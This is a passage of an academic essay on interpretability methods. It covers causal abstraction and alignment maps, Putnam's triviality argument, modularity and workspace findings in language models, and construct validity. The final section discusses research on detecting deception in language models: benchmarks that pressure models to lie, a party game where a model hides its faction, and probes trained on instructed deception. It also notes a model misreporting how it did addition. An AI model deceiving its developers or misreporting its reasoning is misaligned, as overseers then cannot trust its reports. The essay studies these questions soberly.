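The theorem covers interventions that use only values some input could produce, as interchange interventions do. It holds roughly because the activations still contain the whole input, so an alignment map can compute from them whatever the algorithm would have computed. Every output is also reachable from every layer, so the map can then convert a swapped value into an activation that produces the output the algorithm would give with that value.

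Network C shows why the second condition matters. It has the same activations for 1, 2, 3 as for 2, 1, 3, so no map could recover the different sums that right-first needs. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second condition, if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The third condition is less certain to hold, since some networks may have outputs that no activation can produce.

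A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find in practice, so the researchers also tried to learn some maps. They used Pythia, a family of language models with available copies saved during training, and gave the models sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The algorithm then picks the other person.

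Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned this task. But Sutter and colleagues obtained an IIA of 100 per cent for models of all four sizes before training, when their weights were still random, by using a flexible, non-linear alignment map. These untrained models couldn't do the task, so the experiment goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network succeeds.

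The alignment map must have done much of the computation itself. The researchers had trained it on a million interventions to make the network's output match the algorithm's, and it could rewrite the activations before the rest of the network used them. If the network is untrained, a map that learns to do this has in effect learned the task.

Two further results suggest that the situation is less hopeless than the theorem alone implies. In the first, Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another. It failed on the untrained model but still reached 100 per cent on the trained one. In the second, a small network received four lists of numbers and had to judge whether the first two matched if and only if the last two did. One candidate algorithm copied the first list before doing everything else. Its IIA stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than guessing,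 even with a flexible map. The map could exceed 99 per cent only on the examples used to train it, and only when there were just 1,000 of them. The perfect map that the theorem guarantees may therefore be closer to a memorised list of answers than to a description of the network.

### The cup of tea

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem. He argued that every ordinary physical system runs every finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to rules. Suppose a cup of tea cools from 80 degrees to 79, 78 and 77, and an automaton alternates between two states, A and B. If we define A as "80 or 78 degrees" and B as "79 or 77 degrees", the tea goes through A, B, A, B, just as the automaton does. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes John Searle's related claim that any sufficiently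 complex object implements any program under some description.

The usual reply is that this mapping describes only what actually happened. If someone had reheated the tea at 79 degrees, the tea would not have followed the automaton's rules. A real implementation must follow the rules in such hypothetical cases too. David Chalmers added that a computation's states should have separate components, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), people have presumed that such causal and counterfactual requirements would be enough to avoid the problem.

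The theorem of Sutter and colleagues counts against that presumption, because IIA tests what would happen under interventions and the algorithms in the theorem pass it perfectly. Putnam may have anticipated this. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) credits him with arguing that someone free to define states however they like, including by joining unrelated states with "or", can match what would have happened as well as what did happen.

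*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) gives a stricter version of the reply: the physical system itself must be organised to update the variables. The tea fails this requirement, and so does an untrained Pythia model, where the alignment map supplies the variable. This diagnosis seems right to me, but applying it requires a way to tell how much a map contributes.

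*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) quotes Putnam's remark that functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system's states are organised, would imply behaviourism if it were correct. He reasoned that a system with the right inputs and outputs would automatically count as having any internal organisation consistent with them. The same would follow for networks if every alignment map were acceptable. Any network that solved a task would count as running every algorithm for it, so saying it ran a particular one would add nothing to a description of its behaviour. Algorithm would then be a common target only in a trivial sense, and probes and interventions would contribute nothing.

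### Restricting the map

Almost everyone therefore agrees that some alignments shouldn't count. A rule for excluding alignments is helpful if we have a reason to accept it that doesn't depend on which algorithm we hope to find.

The most popular restriction, which has some independent support, is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. A unit typically begins by taking a weighted sum of its input activations, so it can pick out a direction in one step, whereas extracting information encoded nonlinearly might take several layers. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of a linear map also rose roughly in line with the model's ability during training, while a flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to see this as favouring linear maps, but can't turn the intuition into an argument. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored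 higher than the model, which suggests that even these maps can partly learn the task.

Linear maps can miss real structure, since there is evidence that networks encode some variables non-linearly. They can also find structure that isn't there. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that a linear map can combine causally unrelated features into something that behaves like the variable a researcher was looking for. In one of its tasks, an alignment made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. As the paper notes, this doesn't prove that the real variable is absent. Network D shows that two algorithms can pass with linear maps even without parasitic features.

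The restriction can also determine where a variable seems to be. In the task with four lists, linear maps suggested that the network's third layer had mostly lost the information about which lists matched, but with non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) builds linear maps of limited size into its definition of a representation, which at least makes the assumption of linearity explicit.

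Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that this didn't single out one of their circuits, and they question whether a completely different explanation should be rejected because its circuit has one extra unit. Simplicity also depends on what counts as a single step. XOR takes several steps if the available gates are AND, OR and NOT, but only one if XOR is also available.

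A preference for simplicity can even exclude the right answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses a system much like network B, in which either of two units is enough to produce the output. A circuit with only one of the units reproduces the behaviour and is simpler than a circuit with both, but it wrongly predicts that forcing the other unit to 1 will have no effect. Only the larger circuit passes a test that includes interventions on single units.

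The title of that paper refers to a study from 2009, in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had run so many comparisons, without correcting for their number, that some were bound to succeed by chance. *Dead Salmons* proposes an equivalent check for interpretability. The researcher applies the same method to copies of the network with random weights, and counts how many of them score at least as well as the trained network. With *B* random networks, the estimated probability of such a score by chance is:

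> *p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

If 3 out of 100 random networks did as well, *p* would be 4/101, or about 0.04.

The check made a large difference to some probes. In BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive did far better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on random versions only in the middle layers. The third test measured how well a probe on a Pythia model could predict the location of a place from its name. The vectors that the model starts with for each word already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the last layer, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. So the trained model adds something,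 but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

This restriction has the best independent support, because a researcher can apply it without favouring any algorithm. It rules out the perfect scores that Sutter and colleagues obtained with flexible maps, since untrained models got them too. However, a network that fails the check may still contain the information. BERT's outer layers, for example, contain information about parts of speech, though much of it comes directly from the words. The result also depends on whether the researcher randomises all the weights, some layers or only the labels. Passing the check shows that training made a difference, but not which of the surviving algorithms is correct.

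*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a framework of explanatory virtues and uses it to compare interpretability methods. Its companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows why accuracy can't be the only virtue. A complete record of the calculation that led to an output is a perfectly accurate explanation of that output. It formally proves that the network gives that output for that input, but it is usually far too long to be informative.

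The virtues don't all have the same kind of support. If an explanation correctly predicts the results of new interventions, or works for names that weren't used to find it, that is evidence that it is true of the network. The experiment with new names, for example, separated the trained model from the untrained one even with a flexible map. But *Dead Salmons* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, which is a reason to want short explanations, not to expect them to be true. The paper also proves that virtues can't always break a tie. In its example with two units, swapping the units leaves the system unchanged, so no impartial standard could favour one over the other.

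### Is there a fact about the algorithm?

The rival explanations arise in different ways, so I don't think the results support the general conclusion some people will draw, that networks don't really run any particular algorithm and that algorithms exist only in the researcher's interpretation.

Some rival explanations predict different results for an experiment that nobody has done yet. In the example from *Dead Salmons*, the one-unit circuits and the two-unit circuit look equally good until someone forces a single unit to 1. There was a fact about the system all along, but the earlier tests were too weak to reveal it. Further interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. In practice, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the rival explanations of a large network.

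In network D, by contrast, further experiments won't settle whether it runs left-first or right-first. We already know everything about the network, and both descriptions correctly predict what happens under the interventions they specify, just as a square can be correctly described as two triangles joined along either diagonal. There is no fact about which of the two algorithms it runs, but there are many facts about how it works, including that it adds all three digits at once.

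In the untrained Pythia models, by contrast, the algorithm comes mainly from the alignment map, so the perfect score is not a reason to conclude either that the network runs the algorithm or that it runs nothing in particular.

*Dead Salmons* expresses a similar view more formally. Once a researcher has chosen which interventions matter, which explanations to consider and how to measure error, which explanation does best is an objective question. If several tie, the researcher should report all of them instead of picking one. The paper correctly adds that even someone who believes in a single true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. Few interpretability studies currently provide such evidence.

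*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing causal discovery algorithm will recover a causal abstraction of a system, without anyone proposing one in advance, if many of the system's small parts play similar roles. That assumption is plausible for some networks, and researchers can partly test it. But the method's most convincing results so far come from simulated systems whose structure was already known.

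Methods can therefore share an algorithm as their target if researchers specify the algorithm and how it maps onto the network. If network C runs left-first, each of the three methods should give a specific result. Swapping the first unit should change the total as described above. A probe should recover the sum of the first two digits exactly, but not the sum of the last two. If the first unit became stuck at 6, the size of the errors should depend only on the first two digits, which someone could check without looking inside the network.

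## Whether the same kinds appear across networks and brains

Learning that network C adds the first two digits first tells us something about network C. Whether it tells us anything about the next network that learns to add depends on whether the two belong to a projectible category. The same is true of larger subjects, such as grammar, reasoning or cognition as a whole. If any of these is a natural kind that includes neural networks, researchers should be able to confirm some predictions:

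- Networks that acquire the same ability in separate training runs should develop similar internal structure.
- If the kind also includes people, the divisions inside networks should resemble the divisions inside brains.
- Findings about some systems should predict findings about systems or tasks that nobody has examined yet.

Finding the same kinds in networks and brains could support different conclusions about whether cognition is one natural kind. If brains and networks both used one set of parts for grammar and another for arithmetic, that would be evidence for two kinds, and it might count against a single kind that includes both. Experimenters can also find human categories in a network only because they chose tasks or labels that contain those categories.

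### Maps of the same world

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on the same way of representing the world. To compare two networks, they gave them the same items and found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network's activations. If a ferry is close to a harbour and a lighthouse in one network, it should be close to them in the other. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common.

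Huh and colleagues found that vision networks that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than weaker ones did. They also compared language models with vision networks, giving the language models captions and the vision networks the matching pictures. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision networks. The highest score for shared neighbours between language and vision was about 0.16 out of 1. With a thousand or so items, random neighbours would score about 0.01. The match is therefore well above chance, but most neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference.

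The proposed explanation is that pictures and text come from the same world, so networks that learn either of them well will learn the same facts about it. If this is right, we can't learn much about cognition from similar representations. Two accurate maps of Norway look alike because they show the same country, even if one cartographer walked the coast and the other used satellite photographs. We could expect findings about what one network represents to apply to another, but not findings about how it uses that information.

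Similarity is also hard to measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that common measures give larger networks higher scores for reasons unrelated to what the networks have learned. It corrected for this by shuffling which items were paired across networks and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the agreement about which items were neighbours persisted. These comparisons at least don't need a list of mental faculties, though they do rely on photographs taken and captions written by people.

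### Neurons for grammar and neurons for sums

Brain-imaging research suggests that people use largely separate brain networks for language, for formal problems such as arithmetic and logic, for reasoning about how physical objects behave, and for reasoning about what other people think and feel. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) investigated whether language models have the same divisions. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning, 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning.

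Each task consists of pairs of questions that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers wanted to find the neurons that help a model tell such questions apart. (A neuron here is a unit in the part of each layer that processes one token at a time.) They gave each neuron a score:

> attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × sensitivity

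Sensitivity is how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the neuron's activation rose slightly. A neuron with activations of 2 and 0.5 on the two questions and a sensitivity of 0.4 scores (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. It would score zero if it responded identically to both questions, or if the answer didn't depend on it. The score therefore combines measurements similar to those of a probe and an intervention.

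For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains.

Even 3.0 per cent is far above chance, because two random lists of this size would overlap by only about 0.05 per cent. Some of the shared neurons may help with answers of any sort. The separation between domains also weakens as the lists get longer. With the top 5 per cent of neurons, the overlaps were 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent between them. The most important neurons for a task are therefore fairly specialised compared with less important ones, which are much more widely shared.

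To test whether the neurons affect behaviour, the researchers took the list from one task and ran the model on another. They gave the listed neurons the values they would have had on the alternative question, which feeds the model misleading information through those neurons alone. Accuracy fell by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Source of the neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
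|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The separation is clearest for language, while the difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. Giving neurons misleading activations is also more disruptive than zeroing them. In one model, giving the physical-reasoning neurons misleading activations lowered accuracy on other physical tasks by 14.9 points, while zeroing them lowered it by only 3.7. The separation between domains mostly remained with zeroing.

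In a demonstration, the researchers asked a model how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. They silenced 5 per cent of its neurons so that the effects would be easy to see. Without its language neurons, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. When they silenced its physical-reasoning neurons instead, it wrote grammatical sentences but drew false conclusions, for example that the old band would return more closely to its original length.

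Han and colleagues checked whether their method would find these divisions in any model. When they applied it to GPT-2 Small, which can do the language tasks but fails the others, they found only the division between language and everything else. They conclude that the finer divisions depend on being able to solve the tasks. This control is weaker than it looks, because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both questions in a pair, so a method that looks for neurons that change the answer would find little however the model is organised. A better comparison would use copies of one large model saved during training, to see whether the divisions appear along with the abilities.

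Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words. Grouping the tasks by shared neurons matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while grouping them by the meaning of the questions scored 0.39 at best, so similar wording explains only part of the result. The form of the answers might explain more, because the researchers examined neurons at the last token before the answer, and most of the arithmetic tasks and many of the coding tasks have numerical answers. They could test this with physical problems that also have numerical answers.

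The choice of tasks brought human categories into this study. The grouping procedure wasn't given the tasks' domains, but the researchers set it to make four groups and chose the tasks to represent four domains. Finding four groups therefore doesn't show that there are only four kinds. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that many of these tasks have not been given to people in a brain scanner, so the match with human brain networks is partly an assumption. The human network that they associate with formal reasoning fits the scheme awkwardly. It is called the multiple demand network because many kinds of difficult task engage it, whereas the models' formal-reasoning neurons had little effect outside their own domain.

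Han and colleagues compare their result to the wings of bats and birds, which evolved separately because wings are a good way to fly. They suggest that specialisation stops different computations from interfering with one another. Saving energy might explain specialised neurons in a brain but not in a language model, because nothing in its training penalises it for using more neurons. The comparison with wings also shows how limited projection might be, since studying bats' wings can teach us about lift in birds but not about feathers. Similarly, if grammar and arithmetic can fail separately in a brain, we might expect the same in a network without knowing how either of them works. Han and colleagues propose using language models to predict which brain network a new task will engage. This would test projection directly, but they haven't yet done it.

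### A map with 270 regions

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, began with the parts of a network instead of four domains. They took features from sparse autoencoders and grouped those that responded similarly across many tasks into "parcels", named after the regions into which neuroscientists divide the cortex. One parcel responds to contradictions between two statements. For the small language model Gemma 2 2B, they tried between 10 and 300 parcels and chose 270, which had the best combined score for tight clusters, good descriptions and little repetition.

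They then looked for matching parcels in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1. Matched parcels had more similar activation patterns than random pairs, and were more likely to have the same or similar functions. Descriptions of the parcels also predicted how strongly new examples would activate them, and suppressing the parcels linked to an ability harmed that ability more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. This is moderately good evidence that findings about one network apply to another, though all three networks are transformers trained on human text.

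The higher levels of the map rely more on the researchers' own categories. Sun and colleagues took their list of abilities from existing literature and arranged it in four layers: perception, representation, abstraction and application. The layers follow Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify educational goals. To test the order, they trained small models, which learned two-step reasoning better when their training included simpler retrieval or recall than when it had the same number of examples of reasoning alone. But combining two facts requires finding each of them, so almost any learner should show this effect, and it doesn't establish that the network is divided into these four layers.

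Sun and colleagues also used parcels to predict activity in people's brains as they followed natural language. The parcels did better than ordinary model activations, especially in areas that combine information from many sources. This is stronger evidence for the third prediction than the modularity study provides. But the model and the person were responding to the same language, so the parcels might predict brain activity only because both depend on that language. Sun and colleagues say that their comparison doesn't imply biological equivalence.

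The 270 parcels are weak evidence for many narrow kinds, because the number depends on the scoring rule and is close to the highest one tested. The study of failures is more informative. Hallucination and sycophancy, for example, involved different patterns of disruption, which suggests that how a model represents facts is partly separate from how it controls its behaviour.

### A shared store

According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain has many specialised processes that work without our awareness, and a small shared store whose contents are available to all of them. We can talk about whatever is in the store, hold it in mind and reason with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence for a similar store in Anthropic's Claude models.

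The researchers first examined what a model can report. For each token in the vocabulary of Claude Sonnet 4.5, they computed the direction at each layer that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to find what the model was disposed to output in general, instead of what it output in one context. Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at a time, and together they account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

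Although the researchers selected these directions for their connection to speech, the model also uses them to reason. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to identify a spider without naming it. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70 per cent of 50 such prompts. The model can also use the same concept to answer different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps gave the expected answer. Swaps worked much better for countries than for numbers.

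A further experiment tested whether these directions were special. The researchers used another method to find the average activation for each unspoken concept, then split it into a part inside the store and a part outside. The part inside accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer on 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the part outside changed the answer on 28 per cent of trials, and on 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the store in later layers.

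Other tasks don't depend on the store. When "Spanish" was swapped for "French" in the store after a model read a Spanish passage, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Suppressing the store's most active contents reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero and made summaries and translations much worse, but hardly affected judgements of grammar or sentiment.

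Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses from experts whom the company invited. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the study a landmark. They helped develop the version of the theory that describes the workspace in terms of neurons, so the finding also supports their own work. They nevertheless list several differences from the brain:

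- In people, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all. Later analyses of Claude found something similar when the input was a mixture of two countries, but Dehaene and Naccache don't consider this fully demonstrated.
- People can hold about three or four items in working memory. Claude's 25 active directions are often facets of one idea, and the later analyses suggest about six ideas in total, with one or two at each layer.
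- The theory predicts that the brain has special neurons with long connections for the workspace. Claude's store uses the same units as everything else.
- Loops of activity sustain the brain's workspace, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. Its layers, and the text it writes and then rereads, may partly make up for this.

Dehaene and Naccache regard implementation details as largely irrelevant to whether a machine can have conscious processing. But if a natural kind requires a shared mechanism, it matters whether a loop and a stack of layers count as the same mechanism.

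Human categories affected this study in two ways. The researchers chose which properties to test from a theory of the human mind, although they didn't select the directions by whether the model used them in reasoning. They also looked only for concepts that correspond to single tokens, so the store was bound to look verbal. *Verbalizable Representations* suggests that one could define a model's automatic tasks as those that don't need the store, but then it would be trivially true that automatic tasks can proceed without it. The Spanish experiment avoids this problem because its automatic and flexible tasks differ in an obvious way that doesn't depend on the definition.

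### Several ways to add

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that language models have real forms of understanding, in which one internal structure connects many cases. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, a single feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. But they also find that models use such structures in parallel with memorised text and rules of thumb, which work very differently, and they regard this as a difference from human cognition.

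*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the total, another computes its last digit, 5, and together they give 95. When the model is asked how it got the answer, its response describes carrying the 1. Dehaene and Naccache cite this mismatch between method and report as a possible parallel with people, who often invent explanations of their own mental processes.

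A network can also change its mechanism during training. Beckmann and Queloz describe "grokking", in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then suddenly starts solving new ones. Its internal structure usually becomes simpler at this point. The network gives the same answers to its training examples before and after the change, but an earlier finding about how it produces them may no longer hold.

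Parallel mechanisms are a problem for narrow kinds as well as for cognition. If a model adds by a mixture of estimating, remembering and calculating, what we learn from one sum may not hold for the next. The evidence of overlapping neurons doesn't remove the problem, because a list of more than a thousand neurons can contain several separate paths. But people may differ from such a model only in degree, since many people remember 7 × 8 but have to work out 36 + 59.

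Models and people also seem to organise categories differently. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues treated categories as a compromise between compression and detail. Grouping robins and penguins together as birds compresses information, but loses the fact that penguins can't fly. The researchers compared language models with classic psychological data on which items people put in a category and how typical they consider each one. The models' groupings matched broad human categories better than chance, but poorly captured finer distinctions, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. By the researchers' measure, the models' categories were more compressed, while people's kept more detail but were less efficient.

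This suggests that broad findings about human concepts may carry over to models when finer ones don't. However, the comparison used each word's starting vector, before most of the model's processing. Claude's store has little readable content in the first third of the layers, so a model might make finer distinctions later on. The psychologists had also already decided which items and categories to ask people about, so the study could show how well a model reproduces those categories, but not which categories someone would find by starting with the model.

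### Modules and one kind

The modularity study seems to be evidence for several kinds, and the workspace study for one. The results are compatible, because global workspace theory predicts both specialised processes and a shared store, but neither study shows both in the same network. Han and colleagues examined neurons in six models with public weights and didn't look for a store. The workspace researchers examined directions in Claude and say they have no evidence of clearly separate modules outside the store.

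Modularity is evidence against cognition being one kind only if all members of that kind must use the same parts. Something else could unite them, as in Buckner's example of metals. A shared store could unite reasoning about numbers, objects and people, but not everything that cognitive scientists study, because a model can judge grammar and continue a Spanish passage without relying on the store. If parsing a sentence is cognition, as it is on most accounts, the store is evidence for a kind narrower than cognition.

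That narrower kind resembles Buckner's cluster of flexible capacities. Researchers could look for a common mechanism by suppressing the store in one of Han and colleagues' models and repeating all 46 tasks. If formal, physical and social reasoning all got worse but grammar did not, that would be good evidence that the three kinds of reasoning share a mechanism. If each depended mainly on its own neurons, the case for separate kinds would be stronger.

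## Sharing a target without a single kind of cognition

If formal, physical and social reasoning turned out to depend on separate mechanisms, cognition would look less like one natural kind. According to premise 3, behavioural methods, probes and mechanistic interpretability then couldn't have cognition as their common target. Researchers might still use these methods together to describe one system at several levels, explain one behaviour, or measure one specific capacity. Volcanologists, similarly, can combine readings from one volcano without deciding whether volcanoes form a kind.

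### One system at several levels

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate Marr's levels with a supermarket cash register. Its task is to add prices. Its algorithm depends on how it represents numbers. If it uses decimal digits, it can add the last digits first and carry to the next column. Its implementation might be a set of gears or an electronic circuit. Someone who checks the receipts, someone who reads off the carried digit and someone who jams a gear are all investigating the same addition, and none of them needs a theory of what adding machines have in common.

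Applied to a neural network, behavioural tests mostly describe the task, probes help show how the network represents its inputs, and interventions help show which parts perform the computation. The match with Marr's levels isn't exact, because the swaps used in causal abstraction are interventions but test a claim about the algorithm. Davies and Khakzar divide the middle level into semantic interpretation, which identifies what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which identifies the operations it performs on those representations. They point out that without such work we can apply Marr's levels to a trained network only trivially, by calling its activations representations and its entire calculation an algorithm.

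According to He and colleagues, the levels also constrain one another. A register that prints a running total must store that total somewhere, so a description of the task narrows the search for a mechanism. A machine without memory can't run an algorithm that needs memory. If descriptions at two levels contradict each other, at least one needs revising.

An accurate description of a system at one level may not correspond to anything in particular at another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent could use this pattern to predict the program's moves. But the program may choose each move by searching through possible continuations, without any internal state that represents a discovered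 attack, in which case an intervention would have no such state to change.

Smith and colleagues don't think language models work quite this way, and offer the program only to show what is possible. It shows that methods can study the same system without sharing a target. In network C, however, the levels correspond, and one algorithm predicts the results of all three methods. Nobody has yet shown this for most abilities of large models.

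### One explanation of one behaviour

Methods can also share a target by contributing to one explanation, as a stethoscope and an electrocardiogram do for a heartbeat. In *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook describe how Chris Olah and colleagues worked out the way InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, detects curves:

1. They generated images that strongly activated particular neurons, and used them to sort the neurons of the first five layers into families, such as those that respond to lines and those that respond to curves.
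2. They followed the connections backwards from the curve neurons to find out which earlier neurons contributed to them.
3. They checked how the curve neurons responded to natural images.
4. They used artificial shapes to rule out the possibility that the neurons detected a few particular curved objects. The neurons responded to curves whatever their colour and whether or not they were filled in.
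5. They set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the algorithm they had found, and it responded to images much as the original did.

The circuit involves more than 50,000 parameters, but the explanation is short. Early neurons detect edges, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves. None of the five steps would have been convincing alone, but together they support one account of one process. In Kästner and Crook's other example, CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label saying "phone" on it. The mistake made sense once researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

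These explanations don't depend on whether cognition, or even vision, is a natural kind, so they count against premise 3. But they unite the methods only one case at a time. We can know that a behavioural test and an internal measurement both concern curve detection without knowing whether a behavioural test and a probe for flattery have a common target.

Kästner and Crook want explanations of how whole systems work, so a collection of cases would not satisfy them. They also expect findings to transfer between systems, partly because Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argue that systems which perform a complex task efficiently should develop similar functional organisation. That may be right, but it is itself a claim about projectibility. If findings about curve detection in InceptionV1 hold for other networks, curve detection is something like a natural kind, though a much narrower one than cognition.

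### One capacity at a time

Allen's preference for studying specific capacities suggests a compromise. Cognition may be too varied to be a natural kind, while a specific capacity, such as memory for events or curve detection, is a local kind. Methods that converged on such a capacity would share a target, and their findings would apply to more than one network.

Neuroscience gives some reason for caution. Russell Poldrack is well known for criticising attempts to infer a person's mental process from activity in a brain region. The problem is that one region contributes to many psychological functions, as the multiple demand network does, and one function draws on many regions.

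Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a region is active in 60 per cent of memory tasks and 30 per cent of other tasks. By Bayes' theorem:

> P(memory | active) = P(active | memory) × P(memory) / P(active)

If half of all tasks involve memory, the probability that a task involves memory when the region is active is 0.30/0.45, or about 0.67. If only one task in ten does, the probability falls to 0.06/0.33, or about 0.18. So activity in a region that is twice as likely to be active during memory tasks as during other tasks can be a poor sign that someone is remembering.

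Artificial networks present the same problem. Davies and Khakzar note that one neuron can represent several concepts and that a network can spread one concept over many neurons. However, some neurons are partly specialised for grammar or arithmetic, which suggests that the problem has limits.

This doesn't show that there are no local kinds. The same capacity could occur in different networks even if it uses many components and each component serves many capacities, though we couldn't recognise it from a single component. A more serious threat is that a capacity may turn out to be several distinct capacities, as psychologists now think memory is. Two researchers who both say they study memory may then be measuring different things, and they need a way to find out.

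### Construct validity

Psychologists have long worked on this problem, because they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly. A test's construct validity is how well it measures the property it is said to measure. An anxiety questionnaire has low construct validity if it mostly measures how willing people are to complain, even if its results are very consistent.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking this by measuring at least two properties with at least two methods. Scores for the same property from different methods should agree more than scores for different properties from the same method. Otherwise the scores may depend more on the method than on the property. For example, people who tend to tick "agree" whatever the question may get similar scores on an anxiety questionnaire and a boredom questionnaire.

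Suppose we take 500 responses from a language model and score each one for deception and for role-play, using both a behavioural test and a probe. The correlations in this table are invented. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| Scores compared | Invented example that passes | Invented example that fails |
|---|---|---|
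| Deception by behavioural test and by probe | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Role-play by behavioural test and by probe | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Deception and role-play, both by behavioural test | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Deception and role-play, both by probe | 0.25 | 0.80 |

In the example that passes, the two methods' scores correlate well for deception (0.70) and for role-play (0.65), and neither method gives very similar scores for the two properties. In the example that fails, the readings of the deception probe and the role-play probe correlate strongly (0.80). Both probes may have learned to detect something else, such as an instruction to pretend. A researcher who compared only the two methods' deception scores would have found a correlation of 0.30 and might have reported modest support for the probe.

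The methods also have to be reasonably independent. If researchers train a probe on labels from the behavioural test, the probe and the test will tend to agree even when the labels are wrong.

### What each method counts as deception

Deception is a useful test case because researchers have studied it with behavioural tests, probes and internal features. It also matters for safety, since a system that deceives its developers could conceal other problems. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind are concerned with strategic deception (systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome), but the available methods measure simpler things.

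Behavioural tests usually count a statement as a lie if it is false or if it contradicts what the model seems to believe. MASK, a widely used benchmark, records a model's answer in a neutral setting and then pressures the model to give a different one. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses a party game in which the model secretly leads one faction and the other players demand to know its side. The study counts a false answer as a lie without assuming that the model has beliefs.

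Many deception probes learn from instructions instead. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) told the language model Gemma 2 9B to be either honest or deceptive, and followed each instruction with the same statement of fact. They trained a probe to predict from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement was true. Such a probe classifies a state as deceptive if it resembles the model's state after it is told to deceive.

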